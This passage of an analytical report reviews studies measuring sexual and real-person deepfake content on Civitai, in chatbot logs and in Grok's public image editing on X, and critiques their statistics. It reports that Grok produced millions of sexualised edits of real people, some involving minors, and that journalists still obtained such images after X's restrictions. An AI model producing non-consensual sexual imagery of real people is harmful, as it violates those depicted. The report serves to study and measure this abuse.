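The *rise* is harder to explain. Images rated PG more than tripled between October 2023 and June 2024, so ordinary users were not leaving, but images above PG grew elevenfold. Between January and June 2024, images above PG accounted for 87% of the increase in monthly uploads. From June to December, both groups grew by a factor of about 1.9.

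A wave of new users, a popular new model that produced sexual images more easily, or a change in the ratings could each explain why the share was flat, jumped, and then was flat again. A gradual change in taste would not normally produce that pattern. Civitai rated images using Amazon's image-recognition service, open-source classifiers and human reviewers, and making any of these stricter would have raised the share even if what people posted had not changed.

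Wagner and Cetinic favour a feedback loop as the explanation, in which the site rewards sensational images and users respond by making more of them. Wei and colleagues' engagement figures give this some support. NSFW images received 1.6 times as many favourites as other images and 1.5 times as much in tips, though only 1.2 times as many views and slightly fewer comments. NSFW models had 3.3 times as many downloads as other models. But these figures predate the jump, and they don't show whether users who get more favourites then post more NSFW images.

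The rise occurred in pictures of both women and men, so a shift from pictures of men to pictures of women does not fully explain it. Wagner and Cetinic used a classifier to guess the sex of the people shown in a 0.1% sample of the images. Between October 2023 and June 2024, the share above PG rose from 64% to 86% for women and from 32% to 76% for men, although the 32% figure is based on only about 40 men.

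Existing data could largely settle this. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues kept an anonymous code for each user and the date of each image, so one could check what everyone who posted in October 2023 posted the following April. If their share was still near 55%, newcomers caused the rise. If it had also risen to 73%, either the old users had changed their habits or Civitai had changed its ratings.

Demand on Civitai clearly grew in absolute terms, with images above PG rising from 215,000 in October 2023 to 4.4 million in December 2024. The site's growth alone would have produced about two thirds of that increase, even if the share of images above PG had stayed at 55%. These figures don't make 80% a reasonable guess at the share of such images that users of image generators want in general.

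### Chatbots

People also ask chatbots for sexual stories and role-play, which make up around one in twenty messages in the logs of free public chatbots. In *WildChat*, whose users needed no account, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 5% of users' messages as sexual, and these made up nearly nine in ten of its flags. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from another free site, where visitors tried out and compared 25 language models between April and August 2023. The same tool flagged about 5% of these conversations, most often for sexual content.

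The companies' own studies give much lower figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified 0.4% of messages from consumer accounts as games and role-play and 1.9% as relationships and personal reflection. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (Anthropic, 2025) found that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%.

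Only the last of these comes close to measuring the share of use that is sexual. A topic label such as "role-play" includes much that isn't sexual and misses erotic short stories, which would count as fiction. The ChatGPT study also excluded accounts that OpenAI had banned. That makes sense for a study of ordinary use, but it removes some of the people most relevant to misuse. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage sexual role-play, so Claude's users have less reason to keep asking for it.

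At the other extreme, *State of AI* (2025), written by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that role-play accounted for more than half of the text that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. This figure overstates sexual demand for two reasons. The role-play label includes fantasy games, and the share is measured in tokens, which are fragments of words. A role-play chat can go on for hundreds of turns, and the model usually processes the earlier turns again each time, so one long chat can use more tokens than many short questions.

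### Why open access gives higher shares

*WildChat* and ChatGPT ran on models from the same company, so the gap between them can't be mainly due to what the models could write. It more likely reflects who used each one. People with embarrassing requests have good reason to prefer a site that doesn't ask for a name, while people who want help with a spreadsheet have little reason to look beyond the product they already use. Account holders also risk being banned, and their many everyday requests dilute the sexual ones. A thousand sexual requests a month would make up a far larger share of messages on a small free site than on a service that handles billions.

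*GenAI Arena* (2024) describes an open website where visitors compared the outputs of different image generators and voted for the better one. Before releasing the votes, the researchers filtered the prompts with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, which left 1,700 of about 4,300 votes on images generated from text. Sexual content accounted for 85.6% of the removed votes, or about 52% of the original 4,300. That is almost twice the share of prompts that OpenAI's tool flagged on Civitai, though the two classifiers use different definitions.

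But open access alone isn't enough. On the same website, the same filter reduced the votes on edited images only from about 1,100 to 900, and 87.5% of the unsafe requests concerned violent crime. It reduced the votes on videos from 1,200 to 1,100, all because of sexual content, which therefore made up roughly 8% of the total. These numbers are small and rounded, and they count votes rather than visitors, so a handful of persistent visitors could have produced much of the 52%.

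### How much of it involves a real person?

Judging by the available records, only a small share of the sexual images posted on Civitai depicted real people. Wei and colleagues counted 149,227 images made with models that Civitai had flagged as reproducing a real person, or 5.5% of all images up to December 2023. Even if all of these were sexual, they would make up less than 8% of the 1.97 million images tagged NSFW.

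Most were not sexual. For the ten occupations that these models reproduced most often, from actresses to streamers, Civitai had labelled about 10% of the images as NSFW. If that rate holds for the rest, around 15,000 images were both NSFW and made with a model of a real person. That is 0.6% of everything posted, and in the region of 1% of the NSFW images. (The paper also gives a much higher figure, with 33% of images under a "deepfakes" theme, but that theme includes the tag "realistic", which has no bearing on whether the person exists.)

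Roughly 99% of the NSFW images that people posted involved no declared model of a real person. The true share without a real person is lower. Civitai banned explicit images of real people, which gave anyone who made one a reason not to post it there. The count also misses edited photographs and images of celebrities generated from their names alone. Zheng and colleagues did find celebrities' names in Artbreeder prompts that suggested sexual content.

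Some countries prohibit sexualised depictions of minors even when no real child is involved. Wagner and Cetinic examined Civitai's most downloaded models whose files still contained training captions. About 5.6% of those models had captions with tags that usually refer to such depictions.

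## How many shared models and paid requests are for a real person's likeness?

In January 2025, about 15% of the adapters on Civitai each reproduced one identifiable person, and about 7% of the site's bounties, or paid requests, had asked for a real person's likeness. Few of these adapters or bounties openly mentioned sex, but Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so anyone who wanted such images had a good reason not to say so.

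### Names in prompts

Wang and colleagues used software to pick out names in DiffusionDB's prompts. Of the 14 million images, over 65,000 (0.46%) came from a prompt containing "Donald Trump" and over 48,000 (0.34%) from one containing "Joe Biden". The dataset averages about eight images per prompt, so that is very roughly 8,000 and 6,000 distinct prompts. Some of these prompts mocked the politicians, for instance by turning them into Gollum.

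In DiffusionDB's prompts, female celebrities were the next most common group after artists and politicians. Some of the prompts about them were sexual, and Wang and colleagues thought these could count as non-consensual pornography. They don't report how many such prompts they found, so DiffusionDB provides no base rate for likeness abuse.

Counting every name wouldn't show how many prompts ask for a real person's likeness, because many prompts name an artist to get a style, not a portrait. The illustrator Greg Rutkowski's name is among the most common phrases in the dataset. Name counts also partly track fame. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports a search for about 48,000 well-known people in the text accompanying pictures scraped from the web. Trump's name appeared more than twice as often as anyone else's there too, although that text came from ordinary web pages and not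 from users of an image generator.

Prompts can't reveal much demand for pictures of people who aren't famous, because a name alone wouldn't have produced their likeness. An adapter can produce it because its maker supplies photographs of the person. The later counts mostly concern adapters.

### Models of real people on Civitai

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, with 14,908,183 downloads in total. Uploaders chose the tags. The researchers' initial check suggested that almost all of these models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person.

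The models averaged 433 downloads each. The hundred most popular had 1.43 million downloads in total, nearly 10% of all downloads, while the rest averaged about 390 each. Uploads were still growing when the data ended, with almost 2,400 new models in December 2024. Tips for all the models together came to roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model, so few people can have made them for the tips.

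Wagner and Cetinic found Civitai's "person of interest" flag on 33,804 of 221,304 adapters, or 15.3%. The two totals differ by less than 2%, which suggests that neither label is far off. But both describe the same site at almost the same date, so they aren't independent evidence of how common such models are in general.

Many of these adapters depict the same people. To count individuals, Wagner and Cetinic extracted names from the adapters' file names and asked three language models who each person was. They kept an answer only if at least two of the three agreed on the name and country and all three agreed on the gender. Merging duplicates left 8,243 people. The method works only for people with a public record, so it would have missed adapters of private individuals, such as somebody's neighbour.

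The public collection also contains only some of the models people made. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites Civitai's figure of 446,000 LoRA adapters trained on the site in 2024. In January 2025, the site's public collection held 221,304 adapters of all types, including those made in earlier years or trained elsewhere. Even if all of these had been trained on Civitai in 2024, about half of the 446,000 would have remained unpublished.

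Many of the unpublished adapters were probably failed attempts, and there is no public count of how many depicted a real person. The share could well be above 15%, because an adapter of an ex-partner would interest few other users and uploading it would expose whoever made it. But most people who train an adapter on their own face have no reason to publish it either, so a higher share wouldn't necessarily mean more abuse.

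### A later count that looks much lower

The most recent figure is far smaller. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight model hubs for image models that openly advertised something the hubs' rules forbid or restrict, such as sexual content or copyright infringement. By 31 May 2026 it had found 23,947 such models, of which 935 (3.9%) offered a real person's likeness.

The fall from over 34,000 to 935 partly reflects Civitai's removal of its models of real people in May 2025, but much of it must come from the method. The researchers searched for 99 keywords, only ten of them for real-person likeness, so they could easily have missed a model whose page gave little more than an actress's name. However, they counted each version and each copy on another hub separately, which raises the number. The 3.9% is a share of openly harmful models, while Wagner and Cetinic's 15.3% is a share of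 all adapters.

For 16 of the 935, the uploader named the social media creator depicted and said the training pictures came from that person's accounts, which is unusually direct evidence about consent.

### Stable Diffusion and Flux

Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 models by hand to compare two hubs and two families of image generator. Flux, which Black Forest Labs released in August 2024, is a newer alternative to Stable Diffusion that people can also download and adapt.

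The researchers searched Hugging Face and Civitai for models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name. They excluded releases by the developers of Flux and Stable Diffusion, as well as models with under 10 downloads a month on Hugging Face or under 250 in total on Civitai. On Civitai they kept only LoRA adapters. They counted a model as a deepfake model if its title pointed to an identifiable person, even through a role, so a photorealistic "Indiana Jones" would count but a cartoon one would not.

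By this test, 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion models and 29% of the Flux models were deepfake models. The hubs differed just as much.

| Hub and model family | Models labelled | Deepfake models, share of models | Deepfake models, share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 11% | 8.5% |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 35% | 21% |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 0.3% | 0.05% |
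| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 14.5% | 3.3% |

Hawkins and colleagues think Flux made deepfake models more attractive because it produced better pictures and was cheaper to adapt. The timing supports this, since uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped the month Flux was released. In about five months, the Flux deepfake models in the sample gained 722,000 downloads on Civitai, nearly as many as the 759,000 that the Stable Diffusion ones had gained since the site launched.

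However, I doubt the true gap is as wide as 7.3% against 29%, because the search relied on model names. Someone who had already published a Stable Diffusion adapter of an actress would have had good reason to put "Flux" in the name of a new version. The old one might have had only her name, and the search would then have missed it.

The sample left out many popular models of real people. It included 1,884 deepfake models from Civitai, with 1.48 million downloads in total, but left out about 32,555 other "Celebrity" models. If those had all been left out for having fewer than 250 downloads, they would have had at most 8.1 million between them, bringing the total to no more than 9.6 million. The actual total was 14.9 million, so models with over 5 million downloads between them must have been left out for another reason, either because of their names or because they weren't LoRA adapters.

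The difference between the hubs reflects their rules as well as the types of model sampled. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people represented, while Civitai had looser rules that concerned sexual or suggestive depictions. The Hugging Face sample also included complete checkpoints as well as adapters, and checkpoints are less likely to be about one person.

### Why the share of downloads is lower

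In all four rows of the table, deepfake models made up a smaller share of downloads than of models. On Civitai, the average Flux deepfake model had about 670 downloads, compared with about 1,370 for other Flux adapters. For Stable Diffusion, the averages were 950 and 1,300.

This would be expected even if many people wanted deepfakes, because an adapter for one singer is useful only to people who want pictures of that singer, while an adapter that improves lighting is useful to almost everyone. The age of the adapters may also matter for Flux, since the deepfake share of new Flux adapters had reached 44% by December 2024 and the newest adapters had had the least time to gain downloads.

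I'd use the share of downloads to estimate what users want, because the share of models partly reflects the habits of a few very active uploaders (one had uploaded 975 models). The share of models is more useful to a hub deciding how many uploads to review.

### What people paid for

Bounties, or paid requests, are more direct evidence of demand than downloads are. Soon after Civitai introduced bounties in 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many were for likenesses of celebrities and influencers, and at least one was for the likeness of someone with no significant public presence online.

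Ghosh and colleagues later measured how common these requests were among the 4,847 public bounties posted up to January 2025. One annotator sorted 150 bounties without NSFW ratings into eight themes, such as fictional characters, artistic styles and real people. The researchers tested two language models on this sample and chose the one that agreed better with the annotator, GPT-4.1, to label all 2,752 bounties whose example pictures Civitai had rated below R. The model labelled each bounty based on its title, description and pictures.

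GPT-4.1 had to check for a real person first, then for NSFW content, and then for the other themes. It flagged 315 bounties as requests for a real person's likeness, and the annotator confirmed 299 of them.

The remaining 2,095 bounties had at least one picture rated R or higher. GPT models refused to process the most explicit pictures, so GPT-4.1 checked only the titles and descriptions of these bounties. It flagged 31, and the annotator confirmed 24 of them. This brings the number of bounties for real people's likenesses to 323, or 6.7% of all bounties.

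The manual review removed false positives but couldn't find requests that GPT-4.1 had missed. GPT-4.1 found all 12 requests for real people in the test sample, but a sample that small is consistent with a recall as low as 74%. At that recall, the milder bounties would have included about 400 such requests instead of 299, and the overall share would be nearly 9%.

The figure of 24 is even less certain. If someone posted a revealing photograph of a real woman and wrote only "make a model of her", a person looking at the bounty would understand the request, but GPT-4.1 was not given the photograph. The order of the checks creates a second problem. If a bounty had mild pictures but its text asked for explicit images of an actress, GPT-4.1 would have put it under real people, and it would have been counted among the 299 "safe for work" requests.

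The 6.7% is still less than half the share of adapters that depict real people. People had little reason to pay for an adapter of a film star when thousands were available for free, so the bounties probably represent demand that the free adapters didn't meet. Civitai also banned bounties for real people in August 2024, although some continued to appear.

The payments were small. NSFW bounties, which made up 48% of the total, paid $6.00 on average, and the others paid $5.30. The 70-cent difference has a standard error of about 29 cents, so it is probably real but too small to explain much about why people took these jobs. Recorded payments totaled about $27,000, but some requesters apparently paid extra outside the system, so these figures are minimums. Ghosh and colleagues don't report a separate average for bounties seeking real people's likenesses.

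Civitai attached to some bounties for real people a notice that allowed only work-safe, non-commercial images and explained how the person depicted could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 NSFW requests (41.7%) and 43 of the 299 others (14.4%), though the first percentage comes from a small sample. Ghosh and colleagues couldn't tell whether automatic detection or the requesters themselves triggered the notice. If requesters triggered it, those with the most to hide would have been the least likely to do so.

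### Stated purpose and likely purpose

Uploaders rarely stated that a model of a real person was for sexual images. Of the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, 77 had the tag "nude" and 46 had the tag "nsfw", together at most 0.4% of the total. Suggestive tags were more common, with "sexy" on 4,998 models (14.5%) and "pornstar" on 2,975 (8.6%).

Hawkins and colleagues also counted the tags "porn" and "breasts". They don't report how many models had more than one of these six tags, but the share with at least one must be between 14.5% and 24%. It would be 14.5% if every model with any of the other five tags was also tagged "sexy", and 24% if no model had more than one of the six.

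The "sexy" tag is weaker evidence than it looks. Wagner and Cetinic found it on 21% of all Civitai models tagged "woman", most of which didn't depict a real person, so it was no more common than usual on the "Celebrity" models. Uploaders may have added it to attract more views. A "pornstar" tag is more informative, because it describes the person in the pictures and suggests what users would want the model for. (Adult performers can be victims of likeness abuse too. Agreeing to appear in a film isn't agreeing to appear in whatever a stranger generates.)

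The hand-labelled sample shows a similar pattern. Of its 2,081 deepfake models, 257 (12%) also counted as sexual. But the labelling rules automatically counted any model of an adult performer as sexual, which accounts for most of the 257. None of the 130 Flux models in the group had an explicit term in its name.

Descriptions are harder to count because a keyword can appear in a warning. The word "porn" appears 765 times in the descriptions of "Celebrity" models, but some of those uploaders were asking people *not* to make pornography. Others were open about sexual content, including one who explained that the training pictures were NSFW and that the results would tend to be NSFW too.

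Civitai's rules explain much of this reticence. The site prohibited posting sexual or suggestive pictures of real people, but it judged a model mainly by its example images. An uploader could follow the rules by showing an actress in a coat, even if people could download the model and use it to make sexual images of her. Gorwa and Veale note that some people also used training tricks to hide what their models were for.

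A more basic problem with inferring purpose from a model's page is that its maker may have had no sexual purpose, even if others use it for one. Gorwa and Veale point out that users can easily combine a model of a celebrity, which supplies the face, with a pornographic model, which supplies the sexual content. Someone could therefore use an adapter that a fan made for harmless portraits to create sexual images of that celebrity.

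Bounties for real people were also less openly sexual. Civitai gave an R rating or higher to at least one picture in only 7% of them, compared with 46% of other bounties. Many requesters probably kept their requests clean to avoid removal, since I find it hard to believe that they were less interested in sexual pictures than people who posted other bounties.

Others who wanted explicit deepfakes could have gone elsewhere. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) describes a site where people openly bought and sold sexual deepfakes of celebrities, so a low number of explicit requests on Civitai is poor evidence of low demand.

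This evidence does not show that every model was for sexual use. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the Hawkins study, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), describes the models as "intended for the creation of non-consensual, sexualised images of women". The paper claims only that many of them signal such an intent, and its data support that claim.

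### The case for innocent use

People may want a picture of someone famous for many reasons, such as to put an actor into a film that was never made or to make fun of a politician. Hawkins and colleagues counted photorealistic film characters as deepfakes, so some of the deepfake models they counted are fan art.

The best evidence for innocent use is that Civitai had labelled as NSFW few of the posted images in Wei and colleagues' data that were made with models of real people. This suggests that many users made ordinary portraits, but the data doesn't include images that people kept private.

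Satire probably explains more of the prompts than of the models. Politicians were among the most frequently named people in DiffusionDB, but the hundred most downloaded "Celebrity" models included no politicians. Nearly all of those models depicted actresses, singers, adult performers and internet personalities. Politicians may be missing partly because Stable Diffusion could already draw Trump from his name, without an adapter. But that would also have been true of the most famous actresses, and people still downloaded adapters of them in large numbers.

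Few of the public requests seem to be for the requester's own likeness. Ghosh and colleagues found three bounties in which people claimed to want pictures of themselves. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai had no way to check any of these claims, and the woman had no way to confirm that she had agreed. Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the Hugging Face model pages they examined.

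A request can harm the person it concerns even when the requester means no harm. An Instagram influencer told 404 Media that she was "very afraid of what this can become" after learning that someone had posted a bounty for her likeness.

### What a download can prove

Fifteen million downloads are strong evidence that many people wanted tools for making pictures of real people, because hardly anyone would accidentally download an adapter made to depict a particular actress.

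Download counts are much weaker evidence of how many people wanted these models. Civitai had about 3 million registered users in November 2024, so the total is about five downloads per user, but a minority of keen collectors could account for most of them. Some downloads may not have been for making pictures. Wang, Xu and Lin found two Hugging Face archives each holding the same 9,982 model files, and whoever filled them probably never used more than a fraction of the models.

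Other errors make Civitai's count too low, because it omits copies of adapters passed between friends and adapters trained at home.

Downloads also far outnumber the pictures that people posted. By December 2023, Civitai had about 149,000 images made with models of real people. A year later, downloads of "Celebrity" models had reached a hundred times that number. Many of those downloads happened in the intervening year, but there must still have been many for every picture posted on the site. Download counts don't show how many of the downloaded models went unused, so they can't establish even a minimum number of abusive images.

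## What did people ask for when an image editor answered in public on X?

Around New Year 2026, more than half of the pictures that Grok posted on X showed people in revealing clothing or sexual poses. X then restricted the tool, and by mid-January the share was below 10%. In February and March, about 3% of the conversations in which Grok produced a picture contained a confirmed request to sexualise a real person. The early figures and the late one count different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much abuse fell.

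### One reply under a stranger's photograph

Elon Musk, who owns X, announced an image-editing feature on 25 December 2025. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), anyone who hovered over an image on X saw an "Edit Image" button and could type in a change for Grok to make. X didn't ask permission from the person whose image it was, or notify them. Users could also reply to a stranger's post, tag @Grok and describe an edit, and Grok would post the result in the same thread, so they could make and publish a picture in one step without finding a separate tool.

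People were already asking for this sort of edit. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, dates the growth in requests to undress people to the months after August 2025, when Grok's maker, xAI, added an adult-content mode to the separate Grok website. The requests escalated throughout December.

The biggest jump in Grok's images came after Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted the images using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

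A 23-year-old student posted a picture of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. A stranger asked Grok to remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, according to a Bloomberg report in The Star, *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026). A second stranger then asked for something skimpier. The student reported the images to X and got no response.

### Counting the pictures

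*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from AI Forensics, was the earliest large measurement. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and 20,000 images that Grok generated, all from 25 December to 1 January and collected on 2 January. Neither collection used a content filter. Searching for words like "bikini" would have inflated the share of bikini requests and images in the sample.

The posts show how people used the tool. Of all mentions, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the user was replying to somebody else's post. A language model judged that at least a quarter of mentions asked for an image. The wording was plain, with "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" among the common terms, and AI Forensics stresses that users didn't have to get round any safeguard. (The later policy brief describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, but the original report doesn't support that.)

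Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each image showed a person, and whether that person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini. It found minimal attire in 53% of all images, and 81% of the people in those images appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar fractions, though with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Gemini also classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. This count includes fully clothed children and 18-year-old adults. Bouchaud reviewed those images by hand and found that 30 showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

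Conger and colleagues, writing for the *New York Times*, analysed a much larger sample, 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January. They used one model to find images containing women and another to decide whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which researchers have also used on Civitai's prompts and bounties. They found that at least 41% of Grok's images were sexualised images of women. That share of the 4.4 million images would be about 1.8 million.

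The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, produced the most widely quoted estimate, that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days starting on 29 December. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. It also identified 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to 23,338. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation.

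The method cannot support an estimate precise to seven digits. Sampling error for the larger number is only about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, either way. It is proportionally much larger for images of children. The 101 found in the sample are consistent with a total of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about people's ages. Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images* says that both automated tools and manual review confirmed the cases involving children.

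The study's definition of a sexualized image matters more than its sampling. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the full definition, which covers photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, people in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, and pictures that show sexual fluids. The researchers didn't look at the prompts, so they couldn't tell edited photographs of real women from pictures of invented ones. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) notes that the researchers also didn't report how many images were made without consent. It is therefore fair to describe the finding as "three million sexualised images", but not as "three million victims" or "three million deepfakes".

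Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, counted images over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. According to Bloomberg, Grok posted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, and 85% of its images overall were sexualised. If that share applied to the same day, Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour in total. But the *New York Times* count averages over 20,000 an hour. Unless 5 January was an unusually quiet day, Oh's collection probably included fewer than half of Grok's images, and the 85% figure would depend on which ones it included.

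Oh also compared Grok with the five other leading websites for such material, which averaged 79 new images an hour. The comparison supports the conclusion that Grok had become a very large public source. It is weaker evidence of where most such images were made, because Grok published its results by default, and a count of public images misses those that other tools return privately.

### How 65%, 53% and 41% fit together

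Most of the difference between 53% and 41% disappears when both figures count only women. Bouchaud found minimal attire in 53% of images, and about 81% of those showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of all images. That is close to the 41% from Conger and colleagues, but some of the agreement may be luck because the two teams used different software on mostly different days.

The 65% includes men and children, as Bouchaud's 53% does, but it also includes fully dressed people in sexual poses. Bouchaud's data also end on 1 January, before most of the surge, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate covered all of the surge's first week. A real increase and a broader definition would both raise the figure, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

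If women also made up about 81% of the 65%, they would account for 53% of all images, well above 41%. The gap is most likely because OpenAI's tool defines sexual content more narrowly than a rule that counts all swimwear. The tool also flagged far fewer of Civitai's bounties than the site's own ratings did. Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative.

All three figures describe the finished picture. If someone posts a holiday photo of herself in a swimsuit and asks Grok to remove a passer-by, the result counts as minimal attire and would count as sexualised under the broader definition, although she asked for nothing sexual. But a detector looking for bare skin would miss the use of AI to remove a Muslim woman's hijab, which AI Forensics points out is also an intimate violation.

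### A sample chosen for being abusive

*Grok'd*, from the Centre for Information Resilience, a research organisation, classed 89% of a sample of 1,625 requests to Grok as sexualised. The requests all came from a single hour on 7 January. The share was 98% among the 1,168 requests that concerned images of women and 66% among the 457 that concerned images of men.

CIR was looking for abusive requests, so the 89% is not a base rate. It had to search by keyword because X limits access to its data, and it says this introduced selection bias. A request in the same hour to put a hat on a dog had no chance of being in the sample. The 1,625 requests would be most of the total if Grok received 2,000 image requests that hour and about 3% if it received 50,000, and the sample can't distinguish between the two.

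The 1,625 requests also don't give a reliable minimum for the number of abusive requests per hour. At the average rate implied by the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, Grok posted about 11,400 sexualised images an hour, seven times the number of requests CIR found. CIR's search evidently missed most of the activity, and we can't tell whether it missed the same fraction of each kind of request.

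CIR's first recommendation, to block key phrases, has the same problem. CIR concludes that this could quickly curb abuse because more than half the requests used similar or repeated language. The crude requests may have been easy to block. But the data came from a keyword search, which can only return requests that contain the keywords, so they can't show what share of all abusive requests a keyword filter would stop.

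The sample can show how the requests varied. Requests about women were mostly for nudity or exaggerated body parts, whereas those about men more often combined sexual content with ridicule, for instance by making the man look infantile or dressing him in a humiliating outfit. Some of the requests about men would count as likeness abuse even though they contain nothing sexual. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gives examples in which cruelty was at least as prominent as sex, including a bikini added to a picture of a woman's corpse.

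### The restrictions of January 2026

X announced two changes. On 9 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Conger and colleagues date this to 8 January. The standalone Grok app still made pictures for free.

The second change came late on 14 January in the United States (15 January in Europe). X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis". This applied to paying users too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X would also block the generation of new images of real people in revealing clothing, but only where such images were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

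AI Forensics measured the share of images with people in minimal attire again on 13 and 14 January and found it below 10%, down from 53%. This is the best evidence that X did something that worked, because the same organisation measured the same thing both times. Its brief gives no sample size for the second measurement, but a drop of more than 40 percentage points is too large to be explained by sampling error.

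The share had fallen before X announced the block on editing, though, so either X had quietly introduced some safeguards earlier or the paywall caused the drop. AI Forensics favours the first explanation.

The paywall did change who was using the tool. Verified users had made 22% of the images before it and made virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had always been below 10%, the paywall alone could have produced the fall. But for the overall share to have been 53%, everyone else would have needed a share of at least 65%:

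0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65% ≈ 53%

That would mean people without a subscription were more than six times as likely to get such images, which seems too large a difference for this to be the whole explanation. AI Forensics could test this with its existing data by calculating the share for verified users alone before 9 January.

The block also left gaps. Conger and colleagues report that in the following week Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reports that nine Reuters journalists ran dozens of prompts through Grok after X announced its new limits, and still got non-consensual sexualised images. Such tests can show whether a safeguard can fail, but not how often the public tries to make it fail, because the journalists chose the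 prompts.

### What Grok still produced in February and March

Fontana and colleagues made the first large measurement using data from after the restrictions. Their rate, 2.94–3.05% of image conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026, is best read as a minimum. The daily share was usually in the low single digits but rose above 4% on several days and once slightly above 6%, so no single burst of activity explains the total.

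The researchers used language models to sort the 1,526 confirmed conversations by type. One model summarised each conversation and another proposed recurring themes. The researchers dropped one theme as too broad, then had a model score every conversation against the other eleven, allowing a conversation to match several.

| What the user asked Grok to change | Share of confirmed conversations |
|---|---|
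| Make clothing more revealing | 60.4% |
| Change into a sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Remove clothing or increase nudity | 42.2% |
| Swap in a particular costume | 28.4% |
| Add props, visual effects or other people | 25.5% |
| Change the pose or viewing angle | 20.2% |
| Change the material or its transparency | 14.7% |
| Enlarge or alter a body part | 10.3% |
| Alter the cut of a garment | 9.9% |
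| Replace clothing with swimwear | 5.2% |
| Alter the face | 5.1% |

The low figure for swimwear stands out because bikinis had dominated the reports in January and were the only garment X named in its announcement. The figure is consistent with a block that worked for bikinis and less well for everything else. But the table includes only requests that Grok fulfilled, so it doesn't show whether users stopped asking for bikinis or kept asking without success.

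Fontana and colleagues conclude more broadly that many small edits can add up to sexual imagery even if each looks innocent. Opening a shirt button, turning someone round or changing a fabric are ordinary requests in fashion photography. Costume swaps are even harder for a text filter to catch, because the user typically attaches a second picture showing the outfit and asks Grok to transfer it, so the text may contain nothing sexual. The researchers therefore want safeguards to assess the whole exchange, including the original photograph, any reference images and the result, before anything appears in public.

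They support this by noting that 75% of the conversations matched two or more themes. That is weaker evidence than it appears, because the themes overlap. A single request for a bikini could match "more revealing", "sexualised outfit" and "swimwear" without any gradual editing. The data also don't show how often people worked up to a sexual image over several requests rather than asking for several changes in one message. The costume swaps are better evidence, since they show directly that the abusive part of a request can be in the pictures.

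### From 65% to 3%

The main measurements now line up as follows.

| Source | Period | What counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | Person in minimal attire | 20,000 images | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | Sexualised image of a woman | 525,000 images | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 Dec | Sexualised image of anyone, real or invented | 20,000 images | 65% |
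| AI Forensics | 13–14 Jan | Person in minimal attire | Images on X | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | Explicit request to sexualise a real person, fulfilled by Grok | 50,041 conversations with an image | 2.94–3.05% |

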